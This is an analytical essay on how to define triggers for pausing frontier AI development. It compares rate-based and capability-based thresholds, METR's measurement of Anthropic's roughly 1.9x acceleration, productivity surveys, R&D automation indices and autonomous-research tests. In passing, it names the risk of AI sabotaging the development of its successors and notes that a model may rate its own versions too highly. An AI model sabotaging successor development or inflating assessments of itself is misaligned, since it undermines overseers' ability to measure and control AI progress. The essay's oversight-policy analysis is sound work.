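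Davidson therefore wants laboratories to pause when they detect a 2x speed-up, unless they already have strong protections. These include security that would stop a well-resourced state from stealing the model, safeguards against AI sabotaging the development of its successors, and an outside body that must approve high-stakes decisions. The warning sign is three years' worth of software progress within 18 months, plausibly because of AI. He chose the long period to avoid reacting to a lucky run of discoveries. If AI is very probably the cause, luck is a smaller worry, and one year's worth of progress within six months would be enough.

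The argument for a margin is sound, because a trigger set at the dangerous value leaves no time to act. The case for 3x in particular is weaker, since Davidson doesn't show that 2.5x would be safe and presents the proposal as a rough research note.

Davidson's 2x is also much lower than Anthropic's, because he counts only software. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each triple every year. If software progress doubled and computing power kept its usual pace, the combined yearly gain would be 9 × 3, or 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal rate on Anthropic's scale. To reach the 81-fold gain that Anthropic counts as doubling through software alone, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their normal rate. On these illustrative numbers, Anthropic's doubling matches the speed Davidson calls dangerous, which is faster than the speed at which he would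 pause.

Davidson acknowledges that his rate condition gives little warning if acceleration is sudden. Suppose software progress jumped from 1x to 3x overnight. The warning sign would appear only after the laboratory had spent nine months at the dangerous speed, when the previous 18 months would contain 36 months of progress, nine made at the old pace and 27 at the new one. The six-month version would appear after three months.

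He therefore adds a warning sign based on capability level, and either sign is enough for a pause. A laboratory might give each new model ten AI research tasks to do on its own, and assume that a model that completes fewer than five cannot speed up progress much. It only has to be hard to imagine a model failing this test and still tripling the rate of progress, so the test need not measure the speed-up itself.

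Such a test will raise false alarms, and Davidson sets out how to handle them. A laboratory that doubted the result would pause, give a few employees access to the model and run a randomised trial of its effect on their work. If the laboratory then decided to proceed, it would revisit the decision every month for six months and set a new test for triggering another pause.

### What a fivefold threshold lets through

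OpenAI calls its level condition a leading indicator, because it should appear before progress speeds up, and its rate condition a lagging one. Its example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. Such a step would take four weeks at a fifth of the 2024 time, so OpenAI evidently estimated that the original took about twenty weeks.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this condition would be met far too late. OpenAI does not define "several months", so the post assumes six. Six months at 5x is 2.5 years of progress at the 2024 pace. That amounts to six or seven improvements the size of the one from o1 to o3, whereas six months at the 2024 pace would have brought one.

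The author puts the total at roughly three years of progress, which leaves about half a year for the climb from 1x to 5x. A steady climb averages 3x, so it would produce half a year of progress in only two months. A year-long climb would add three years of progress and bring the total to 5.5. The estimate also assumes that the pace stops rising at 5x, which the author doubts. Three years is therefore a cautious figure for a six-month reading, though a three-month reading would give only 1.25 years plus the climb.

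The pace of progress is a better argument against OpenAI's threshold than the total. Davidson's 2x condition also allows three years of progress before it triggers, since that is exactly what it has to detect, but that progress is spread over 18 months. A laboratory that stops at 2x also has more time to act, because each month of delay after the trigger allows two months of progress at the baseline rate, compared with five at OpenAI's threshold.

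The author's other main complaint is that OpenAI names no metric for deciding whether one generational improvement equals another. Even the trend in pretraining efficiency is known only roughly, and recent gains from later stages of training are harder to measure. The complaint is fair, but the uncertainty is partly a reason to set a high threshold, because noise that could hide a doubling or be mistaken for one is less likely to be mistaken for a fivefold speed-up that lasts for months.

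OpenAI's framework partly addresses the objection that its trigger comes too late. The leading indicator can trigger a halt on its own, before any speed-up, and the lagging indicator is a backstop. The framework also has an earlier level, "High", for a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI intends this level as notice to prepare for Critical, but the only safeguard it requires at High is tighter security. The post argues that a superhuman AI researcher is itself too late a warning, and that OpenAI describes no test for one. This argument is convincing for anyone who wants to stop before full automation. In the acceleration case, OpenAI would never halt, because 2.5x is below the lagging indicator's threshold and an AI with poor judgement would not count as a superhuman researcher.

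The author would instead halt development once an independent body finds that METR's time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the author assumes, models would reach that threshold in about two years. When one reader gave reasons to stop immediately, the author agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future threshold would be more politically acceptable.

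This proposal bases the trigger on a capability level instead of a rate of progress. It is much clearer than OpenAI's wording, but it could miss the acceleration case, because a two-month research task includes choices and judgements that the AI in that case makes badly.

### Joining conditions by "or" and by "and"

Since each kind of trigger misses different cases, most of these proposals use both. Anthropic has changed how it combines them. An early version of its policy, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, set a threshold that a model could meet either by automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by causing dramatic acceleration. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into separate thresholds with separate safeguards. The present policy can again be triggered by either a capability level or a rate of progress, but the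 level is much higher.

A trigger that joins its conditions by "or" fires at the earlier of the two events, and one that joins them by "and" waits for the later. In the imagined laboratory, "or" would fire in both cases and "and" in neither. The effect on errors follows from simple probability. Suppose the level condition would miss 20% of real explosions and the rate condition 30%, and that in a year without an explosion they would raise false alarms 10% and 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the results are:

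| Trigger | Missed explosions | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| Level alone | 20% | 10% |
| Rate alone | 30% | 5% |
| Level or rate | 6% | 14.5% |
| Level and rate | 44% | 0.5% |

These error rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any rates. A trigger that joins two conditions with "or" never misses more explosions than the better condition alone, and one that joins them with "and" never raises more false alarms than the better condition alone. The size of the improvement depends on how independent the conditions' errors are. If both conditions relied on the same benchmarks, a fault in the benchmarks could make both fail at once, and the "or" trigger might still miss nearly 20% of explosions. A drafter who uses "or" should therefore base each condition on different evidence, such as tests of autonomous research for the capability level and the performance of successive models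 for the rate of progress.

A trigger that can be set off by any one of several conditions may also include a condition with several requirements, all of which must be met. Anthropic's rate condition requires a doubling, a plausible cause, and a prospect of further acceleration. OpenAI's requires a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. Each added requirement prevents some false alarms but delays or blocks some real ones.

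If the first pause is short, it is better to trigger it when either the capability level or the rate of progress crosses its threshold than to require both. A missed intelligence explosion may be impossible to undo, while a false alarm delays work by some weeks. Frequent false alarms, however, would soon turn companies and governments against the trigger. Forethought's proposal shows how to limit the harm from false alarms. A laboratory that sees three years of software progress in 18 months would pause at least temporarily, and use the pause to find out whether AI was the cause and whether progress would slow again. The length of the pause would then depend on whether AI was shown to be the cause. Requiring both thresholds for a longer pause would be a mistake, because a laboratory running at 2.5 times its old pace could then resume if it was still below the capability level.

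## Measuring how much faster AI progress has become

A rate-based trigger needs a figure for the speed-up, and someone has to calculate it from the scores of actual models. Suppose a company's best models gained 15 points a year on a capability index during the baseline period and 28 points over the past year. The speed-up is 28 ÷ 15, or about 1.9. To produce that figure and interpret it, an analyst has to:

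1. choose an index of capability;
2. fit a line to the scores from the baseline period and take its slope;
3. fit another line to the recent scores;
4. divide the recent slope by the baseline slope;
5. estimate how much of the change comes from AI and how much from other causes, such as more chips or more staff.

Every step except the division involves judgement. METR's assessment of Anthropic, the first independent measurement of this kind inside a frontier laboratory, gives an idea of how much those judgements matter.

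### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Its team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

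thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about fifteen interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data for the same reason.

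The main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, the company's internal capabilities index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range is the team's opinion, not the result of a statistical test, although thezvi calls it a confidence interval. Most but not all of the team accepted the doubling, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text.

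METR had not expected a clear acceleration. Research yields diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so METR thought other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. It is therefore unlikely that METR found an acceleration because it expected one.

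### Index points that may not be equal

Epoch AI's public ECI combines 37 benchmarks. Anthropic's version probably draws on a larger, internal set. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he could not get a clear explanation of how the two differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's scale. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because he thinks agentic coding matters more for starting a feedback loop.

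Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same number, doesn't change the ratio of slopes. Todd had heard that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. Such a mistake would distort a comparison with Epoch's scores but would not change the measured speed-up.

A scale whose points vary in size can show a speed-up that never happened. Suppose each point above 150 represents half as much improvement as each point below it. A company improving its models at a constant pace would gain points twice as fast once they passed 150. An analyst would then report that progress had become twice as fast, and could not detect the mistake from the scores alone.

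One check is to repeat the calculation on a measure with different units. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, reports that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings a year and threefold growth is 1.6, so the speed-up on this measure is about 2.1. This is weak support for METR's 1.9, because the acceleration came mostly before METR's recent period. The post also predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing power.

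Another problem with using time horizons as a trigger is that scores stop rising once models can do nearly everything in a test, even if their abilities keep improving. Todd estimated that Claude Mythos, released in April, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's collection takes 30 hours.

The AECI also covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers a program or a language model can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Much of AI research is messy, so the index could overstate how close the company is to automating its own work. But METR also saw signs that growth in the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The direction of the error is therefore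 unclear, so a drafter can't correct for it with a fixed discount.

### A baseline to suit the drafter

The choice of baseline can decide the result even when everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose the company in the opening example gained 8 points in 2023, 14 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 28 in 2026:

| Baseline period | Average yearly gain | Speed-up in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 12.7 | 2.2 |
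| 2024–2025 | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 16.0 | 1.8 |

A trigger set at two would fire only with the longest baseline. The choice of baseline is just as open with real data. According to Todd, Epoch believes that the ECI began rising faster in early 2024, so a baseline that reaches further back will be slower and produce a larger speed-up.

METR's headline comparison starts in March 2024, so it leaves out most of the slower years. One reason METR gives for why its estimate could still be too high is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If so, part of the later acceleration was Anthropic catching up.

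METR also repeated its calculation with models from all developers, and the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to real progress and 1.4 may be too low.

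The same thing had already happened with Mythos. On Anthropic's index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside analysts converted Anthropic's figure to Epoch's scale and found that Mythos was roughly on trend. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that both conclusions came from the same data. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but close to the trend for the whole field.

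A trigger based on comparing each company's progress with its own past progress will therefore pause a company that is catching up with its rivals. Measuring progress across the whole field avoids this, but it would miss a feedback loop in one company until that company's models were clearly ahead of the rest.

Combined figures can also show growth accelerating when no single company's growth is. Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up. Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to game, but a trigger based on the combined total would react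 to a change in market share.

### The recent slope and unreleased models

The recent slope is hard to estimate because it is fitted to few models. Halving the period while keeping the same number of models doubles the error in the slope. A single unusual model can also look like a change of pace. In the opening example, a company that kept improving by 15 points a year but made one extra jump of 13 points would gain 28 points that year, the same as if its pace had nearly doubled.

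Only the scores of later models can show whether Mythos was a one-time jump or the start of a steeper slope. Gains would return to 15 points a year after a jump, but continue at 28 if the slope had changed. Anthropic had three later models that the public had never seen, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reported that their training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, respectively. Because these models' scores kept climbing, thezvi rejects the view that Mythos was a single jump.

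Epoch's ECI, in contrast, stayed near its earlier trend up to September 2026. It can score only models that outsiders can test, so faster progress inside a company appears in it only after a release, if at all. If the delay between training and release stayed constant, the index would show the same acceleration some months late, but a lengthening delay would hide part of it. A company could lengthen the delay on purpose if a trigger counted only released models.

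However, unreleased models explain only part of the difference between the two indices, the step from 1.7 to 1.9. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models the company had not released. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Anthropic's different mix of tasks and from comparing one company with itself instead of with the field. METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, is much closer to Epoch's findings.

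The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only how widely the models scatter around the fitted lines, assuming that the index, the baseline and the set of models are right. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which would mean Anthropic was moving nearly three times as fast as before. With a threshold of two, either side of a dispute could find a defensible analysis to support its position. A legal definition would have to fix the method, including which models count and how to treat outliers, before anyone sees the data.

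### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. More compute may still have improved the models, but it can explain why progress sped up only if compute growth also sped up.

In May, when Mythos was the only model clearly ahead of Anthropic's trend, Todd considered several explanations for its lead. The model might be a fluke, or the product of an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. Its price was about five times that of its predecessor, which suggested a much bigger model. AI might also have acquired general skills in planning and correcting errors, or might have made the company's researchers much faster. Todd favoured the fluke and the large training run, but both explanations look weaker after METR's assessment, since later models continued the faster trend and training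 compute did not accelerate.

METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this number very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

The 80% is AI's share of the extra progress, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the baseline, the extra is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7. Without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the baseline, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.2). This assumes that AI contributed nothing during the baseline period. If it was already helping then, progress without AI would be slower and the ratio larger. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling relative to both the past and a world without AI. The second comparison is far harder to measure because nobody can observe that world.

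Outsiders can check little of the evidence for this attribution. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Its findings did depend on that evidence, which includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have only METR's conclusion that it saw no significant limit on progress from algorithms, chips or data over the next twelve months. METR is not confident of this conclusion, because its view changed several times as it received more information.

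ETV Bharat printed Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's defence of the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason is a good one, because publishing the causes of an acceleration could spread it. But the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement, as it must for METR's separate review of Anthropic's August risk report. METR has some independence, since it is funded by donations and accepts no fees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. However, it depends on companies for access, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public the same month.

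### Why a twelvefold uplift is not a twelvefold speed-up

Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them twelve times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The company's models did not improve twelve times as fast, because experiments also need chips.

A standard formula from economics describes the relation. If L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments, the rate of progress is proportional to

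L^α × C^(1−α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much progress depends on labour. If AI multiplies effective labour by an uplift u and computing power stays the same, the rate of progress rises by a factor of u^α. With α = 0.25, an uplift of 12 gives 12^0.25, or about 1.9.

The match with METR's slope is tempting, but 0.25 is only an illustrative value. Other values give very different answers:

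| Uplift | α = 0.25 | α = 0.39 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The middle column uses the α implied by Todd's conversion, in which a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity speeds up progress about 1.2 times. With that α, a speed-up of 1.9 would need only about a fivefold uplift, less than half of what staff reported. Anthropic has estimated that a fourfold uplift would speed up its progress less than twofold, which implies an α below 0.5.

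The match is weaker still because METR's slope covers a whole year, and staff reported an uplift of twelve only at the end of it. Anthropic's researchers had estimated an uplift of about two in February, with Claude Opus 4.6, and about four for the first version of Mythos. With α = 0.25, uplifts of two, four, six and twelve give speed-ups of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.9, which average 1.5. If the reported uplifts and the measured slope are both right, either α is higher than 0.25 or something besides labour also sped up.

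The formula also assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for scarce chips. That is not true in the imagined laboratory, where experiments take seven of every ten weeks, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1.4 unless someone shortens the experiments.

### What staff surveys and trials can add

METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence. It came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with little effort, and gains in individual productivity do not produce an equal gain for the company. People may also mean different things by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the earlier fourfold claim precisely. For the claim to be true, Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it, including in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood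 Research considers an effect of that size very unlikely. Greenblatt's own estimate, which Todd cites, was about 1.6.

METR's trial of early 2025 supports this scepticism. The 16 software developers in it believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and their estimates of its effect on their working time were too favourable by about 40 percentage points. The trial provides little evidence about how AI affects developers' speed now, because the models have improved enormously, but it still shows that people judge their own gains badly.

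METR later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and about the value of their work. The median answer was a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on how METR worded the question. One reason for the gap is that people take on tasks because AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher may build an interactive data display that would once have taken days but matters little to the project. Counts of code also include work of little value, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

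Even the lower answers may be inflated. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported lower gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also not representative.

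The trend in answers over time may be more useful than any single answer, because it is still informative if people exaggerate by a steady proportion. Respondents put the value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. They estimated the March 2025 figure from memory a year later, so METR wants to survey the same people repeatedly. It also advises companies to survey larger groups, to ask about value instead of speed, and to question managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

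A randomised trial avoids the problem of self-assessment, but trials are becoming harder to run because working without AI takes more and more extra effort. METR has suggested taking AI away from randomly chosen survey participants for a month to find out how much access is worth to them. A similar experiment inside a frontier company would measure uplift much better than a Slack poll. But if the staff are right about the twelvefold gain, each participant who went without AI would lose about eleven-twelfths of a month's output.

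## Measuring AI's share of research work

A level-based trigger can fire when AI does a stated share of the research. Companies already publish such shares. For August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI did zero, 26% or over 90% of its research, depending on how independently AI must work for the work to count. A drafter who writes "half of all research" into a clause therefore has to specify how independent the AI's work must be to count toward that half.

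### Four shares for one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, who cost $50 million a year. Before AI, they spent two-thirds of their time writing code and the rest choosing questions and interpreting results. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the researchers spend half as long directing and checking the AI as they used to spend writing code. AI leads five of the laboratory's twenty kinds of task. Running the AI costs $10 million a year, and the chips for experiments and training cost another $140 million.

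| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code that AI writes | Lines by AI ÷ all lines | 90% |
| Staff hours that AI replaces | Half of two-thirds | 33% |
| Kinds of task that AI leads | 5 ÷ 20 | 25% |
| AI's part of spending on labour | 10 ÷ (10 + 50) | 17% |

A threshold of 50% would fire on the code and on nothing else.

Hours replaced is the most meaningful of these shares, but someone has to estimate how long people would have taken and whether they would have done the work at all. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so Claude did not replace four years of anyone's work. Counting the hours that AI itself works would be a worse measure. Mint's *AI's role in building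 AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If 5,000 people worked fifty hours a week alongside them, the agents would account for about 95% of all hours worked.

Spending is easier to audit, because companies keep accounts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the capital share of research spending, among other metrics, because benchmarks may not reflect how much AI automates in practice. The capital share is the fraction spent on things such as computing power instead of people. In the imagined laboratory, it is 75%, but it would be 74% without any AI labour, because most of the money pays for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to break spending down further, into people, data, computing power for experiments, and computing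 power for running AI that does research.

With that split, an auditor could calculate AI's share of labour spending, but the result would still depend on prices. If the cost of running the models halved, AI's share would fall from 17% to 9% even though AI did the same work. A spending threshold would therefore need a fixed price for each unit of AI labour, and a model that does more per dollar would make that price outdated.

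### Code shares and what the code achieves

Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026. Anthropic attributed over 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May to Claude. Its leaders have also said 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The company calls the lower figure conservative because its attribution misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes code that other programs generated automatically. If the threshold for a pause were 85%, the decision could depend on whether scripts and experimental code are counted.

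A high share also doesn't show that AI has replaced anyone's work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% was still 1.6 times as much as the engineer merged per day in 2024. AI's share could therefore have reached 80% just by adding code, without replacing any that people wrote. That probably isn't what happened, since some employees have stopped writing code altogether, but the share would be the same in either case.

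Growth in code is also a poor guide to results. Anthropic reports that programmers made about a billion commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub in 2025, and that by mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. That count doesn't measure how much of the new code ended up in useful software.

At Anthropic, code per engineer grew by a factor of 8, and the pace of model improvement grew by a factor of 1.9. The two figures cover different periods, but using the growth in code to estimate the growth in the pace of improvement would overstate it about fourfold.

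### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates a task. Epoch AI had listed over sixty research tasks in six categories and scored each on this scale.

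At AL0 (automation level 0), AI plays no part in a task. At AL3 ("collaborates"), it does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use with no human involved.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The March date given earlier for the 1% comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues, not from the company. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. By subtraction, more than 64% was at AL3, so Claude's share is very sensitive to where the raters drew the boundary between close direction and supervision. If they had moved a quarter of the AL3 work up one level, that share would have been about 42%.

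Anthropic's own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. A model may rate another version of itself too highly, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked the ratings. The trend is also less reliable because a new rating model, or a change in what people write down about their work, could move the index even if the work stayed the same. METR's finding that staff use the models mostly as assistants is consistent with an index that puts most work at AL3 and none at AL5, but it does not confirm the 26%. According to thezvi's account of METR's summary, METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

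Two readings are also too few to show where the index is heading. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly near by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August values reaches 50% in about February 2027 and 90% towards the end of 2027. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same values reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. If the S-shaped curve proved right, regulators who had expected the straight line would have most of a year less to prepare for 90%.

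### The limit set by the remaining human work

Amdahl's law, the rule that the tasks AI cannot do limit the whole process, also has an exact form. Let f be the fraction of research time, as it was before AI, that AI speeds up, and let k be how many times faster that part becomes. If the research used to take one unit of time, it now takes (1 − f) for the unchanged part and f/k for the rest. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

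speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does 80% of the work (f = 0.8) 12 times as fast (k = 12), the whole takes 0.2 + 0.067 = 0.267 of the original time, a speed-up of 3.75. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so the speed-up could not exceed 5.

| Fraction sped up | Speed-up if k = 12 | Speed-up if k is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 5 |
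| 90% | 5.7 | 10 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 100 |

In the right-hand column, going from 95% to 99% multiplies the speed-up by five, the same factor as going from 0% to 80%. The last few per cent matter most, at least when AI is vastly faster than people. They matter less when AI works at twelve times human speed, because AI's working time then makes up most of the total.

f is the share of research time, as it was spent before AI, that AI now speeds up. The share of code that AI writes is the wrong number to use, because writing code is only part of research. If coding took 40% of the time and AI now does 80% of it instantly, f is 0.32 and the speed-up is at most 1.5. A survey of how people spend their time now is just as misleading, because the accelerated work takes less time than it used to. In the example with f = 0.8 and k = 12, that work takes up only 25% of the new total,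 so a survey would give 0.25 for f instead of 0.8.

METR's guess about AI's part in Anthropic's acceleration implied that progress is about 1.6 times as fast with AI. Applied in reverse, the formula implies that AI must have removed at least 37.5% of the time each advance used to take. But Claude led only 26% of the work in August. If the index corresponds even roughly to time, a substantial part of the gain must come from work in which people still direct AI closely, and a trigger that excluded such work would leave out that part of the gain.

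Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because people could then spend most of their time choosing them, which is a single-digit percentage of the work. The formula implies a large acceleration but not a compounding one. If people must do 5% of the work at their old speed, progress can become at most twenty times as fast, unless that 5% keeps shrinking. How far it can shrink is unknown. Chan, Winter and colleagues find no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

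The formula assumes that the work AI doesn't speed up stays the same, but companies reorganise. If AI writes more efficient experiments, that part gets shorter too, and the true speed-up is higher than the formula gives. If AI creates new work for people, the speed-up is lower. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. If extra review added a tenth of the original time in the example, the speed-up would fall from 3.75 to 2.7. Anthropic has since introduced an automated reviewer that checks every change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Automated review may therefore ease the bottleneck, but only to the extent that people trust AI to check AI's work.

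### Whether 50% or 90% could be a trigger

The share of code written by AI is now useless as a trigger for a pause. Google and Anthropic passed 50% some time ago, and Anthropic is at 90% by one of its own counts, yet AI research there still depends on people. The share of work AI does fully autonomously would trigger too late, since it was still zero while Anthropic's pace nearly doubled.

The share of work that AI leads is a more promising measure if the auditor weights each task by the time it took before AI. Epoch AI's list of tasks would be a reasonable start, but Epoch compiled it from a literature review and brainstorming and says it may have missed some. Simply counting the sixty-odd entries would also give a trivial task the same weight as choosing what to research.

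If the share is weighted by time, 50% is a much better threshold than 90%. When AI leads half the work, speeding up that half alone can at most double the pace of research, which is the speed at which Forethought proposes pausing. At 90%, the possible speed-up is tenfold, so a pause would probably come too late. Measurement errors also matter far more at 90%. An auditor who can measure the share to within five percentage points could place the maximum speed-up between 1.8 and 2.2 times at the 50% threshold, but only between 6.7 and 20 times at the 90% threshold.

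Even the lower threshold should start an investigation and perhaps a short pause, not a long one, because a laboratory could pass it with little acceleration if chips are what limits its research. To apply it, an auditor would have to count:

- the hours that each kind of task took in a fixed period before AI, including tasks such as planning and meetings that leave few records;
- the hours people still spend on each, with directing, reviewing and redoing AI's work included;
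- tasks that exist only because of AI, kept apart so that they cannot inflate its share;
- what the company spends on running AI for research, as a check that comes from the accounts instead of from anyone's judgement.

People from outside the company could rate a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings. If the raters made no mistakes, a sample of about 385 tasks, drawn in proportion to the time they used to take, would estimate a share near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor metrics like these with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

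Even if a company counted honestly, it could stay below the threshold for as long as it chose by having people direct work that AI was able to lead. This is possible because Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between automatable and automated research also applies to single tasks. An auditor would therefore need to know what the models can do unaided, regardless of what the company currently lets them do.

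## Testing whether AI can do research on its own

To find out what a model can do unaided, an auditor has to give it research to do and mark the result. "Autonomous research" covers several abilities, however, and a model may have some and lack others. A usable legal definition would set a pass mark for each ability, including how often the model must succeed and how much it may spend. One possible set is:

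| Ability | What the AI must do without help | How often | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Propose questions that experts prefer to the staff's, without knowing whose are whose | Half the time | Cost of the staff's planning time |
| Designing experiments | Write a plan that reviewers accept unchanged | As often as senior staff | Cost of the staff's planning time |
| Running experiments | Write the code, run it and repair faults | 95% of experiments | Staff's cost, plus chips wasted on failed runs |
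| Judging results | Predict which findings will hold up when someone repeats the work | As often as senior staff | Cost of the staff's analysis time |
| Working for weeks | Finish a whole project, starting again if an approach fails | Half of projects | Cost of the same project with human researchers |

The numbers are illustrative, but they differ for a reason. People often pursue questions that lead nowhere, so AI only has to match them at choosing questions. It needs a higher success rate at running experiments, because small failures add up. If a project has twenty steps and nobody corrects mistakes, a 95% success rate per step gives a 36% chance of finishing, and an 80% rate gives about 1%. An agent that notices and repairs its own errors will do better, so the ability to work for weeks needs a separate test.

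The cost limit excludes AI that can do the work only at a price nobody would pay. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains METR's proposed measure for this, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

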